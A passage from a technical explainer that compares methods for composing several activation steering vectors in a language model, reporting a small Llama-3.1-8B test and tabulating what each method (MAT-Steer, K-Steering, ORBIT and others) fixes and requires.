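MAT-Steer made all three worse, in contrast to its original results. The test used the layer from the original study of Llama-3.1-8B and a strength chosen by a search on 48 prompts, so another setting might have worked better. ORBIT, run here without its boost, made answers shorter and slightly more coherent but left helpfulness almost unchanged.

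### What each method still needs

Each method deals with some causes of failure and introduces its own settings.

| Method | Problem it addresses | What the user has to choose or train |
|---|---|---|
| Subtracting the overlap | One vector changes the component along another | Which vector to leave whole |
| Setting amounts | Order of application, and different starting activations | A strength range and a target for each concept |
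| MAT-Steer | Conflicts at the same token, and needless edits | Labelled examples, gates, vectors and penalty weights |
| Dynamic Activation Composition | Strength that is too high once the concept is present | A rule that converts changes in probability into strength |
| Separate layers | Concepts that respond best at different depths | A layer and strength for each concept |
| K-Steering | A fixed direction that does not suit every activation | A classifier, step size and number of steps |
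| ORBIT | Unequal vector lengths, and growth in the activation | A gate threshold and, optionally, a boost |

Adding another concept takes the least work with methods that need no training. MAT-Steer requires learning its gates and vectors again. K-Steering can combine any concepts its classifier was trained on, but a new concept requires new training. ORBIT needs only a new plane and a new shared subspace, although anyone using the boost must also find a new strength for each combination.

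Three of these methods define success at the layer they edit: setting amounts uses a coordinate, MAT-Steer a match between activations, and K-Steering a classifier score. Each can succeed by its own measure and still fail if later layers make the concepts interact. ORBIT intervenes again at every later layer, which might counteract some of these interactions, but its experiments don't test this.
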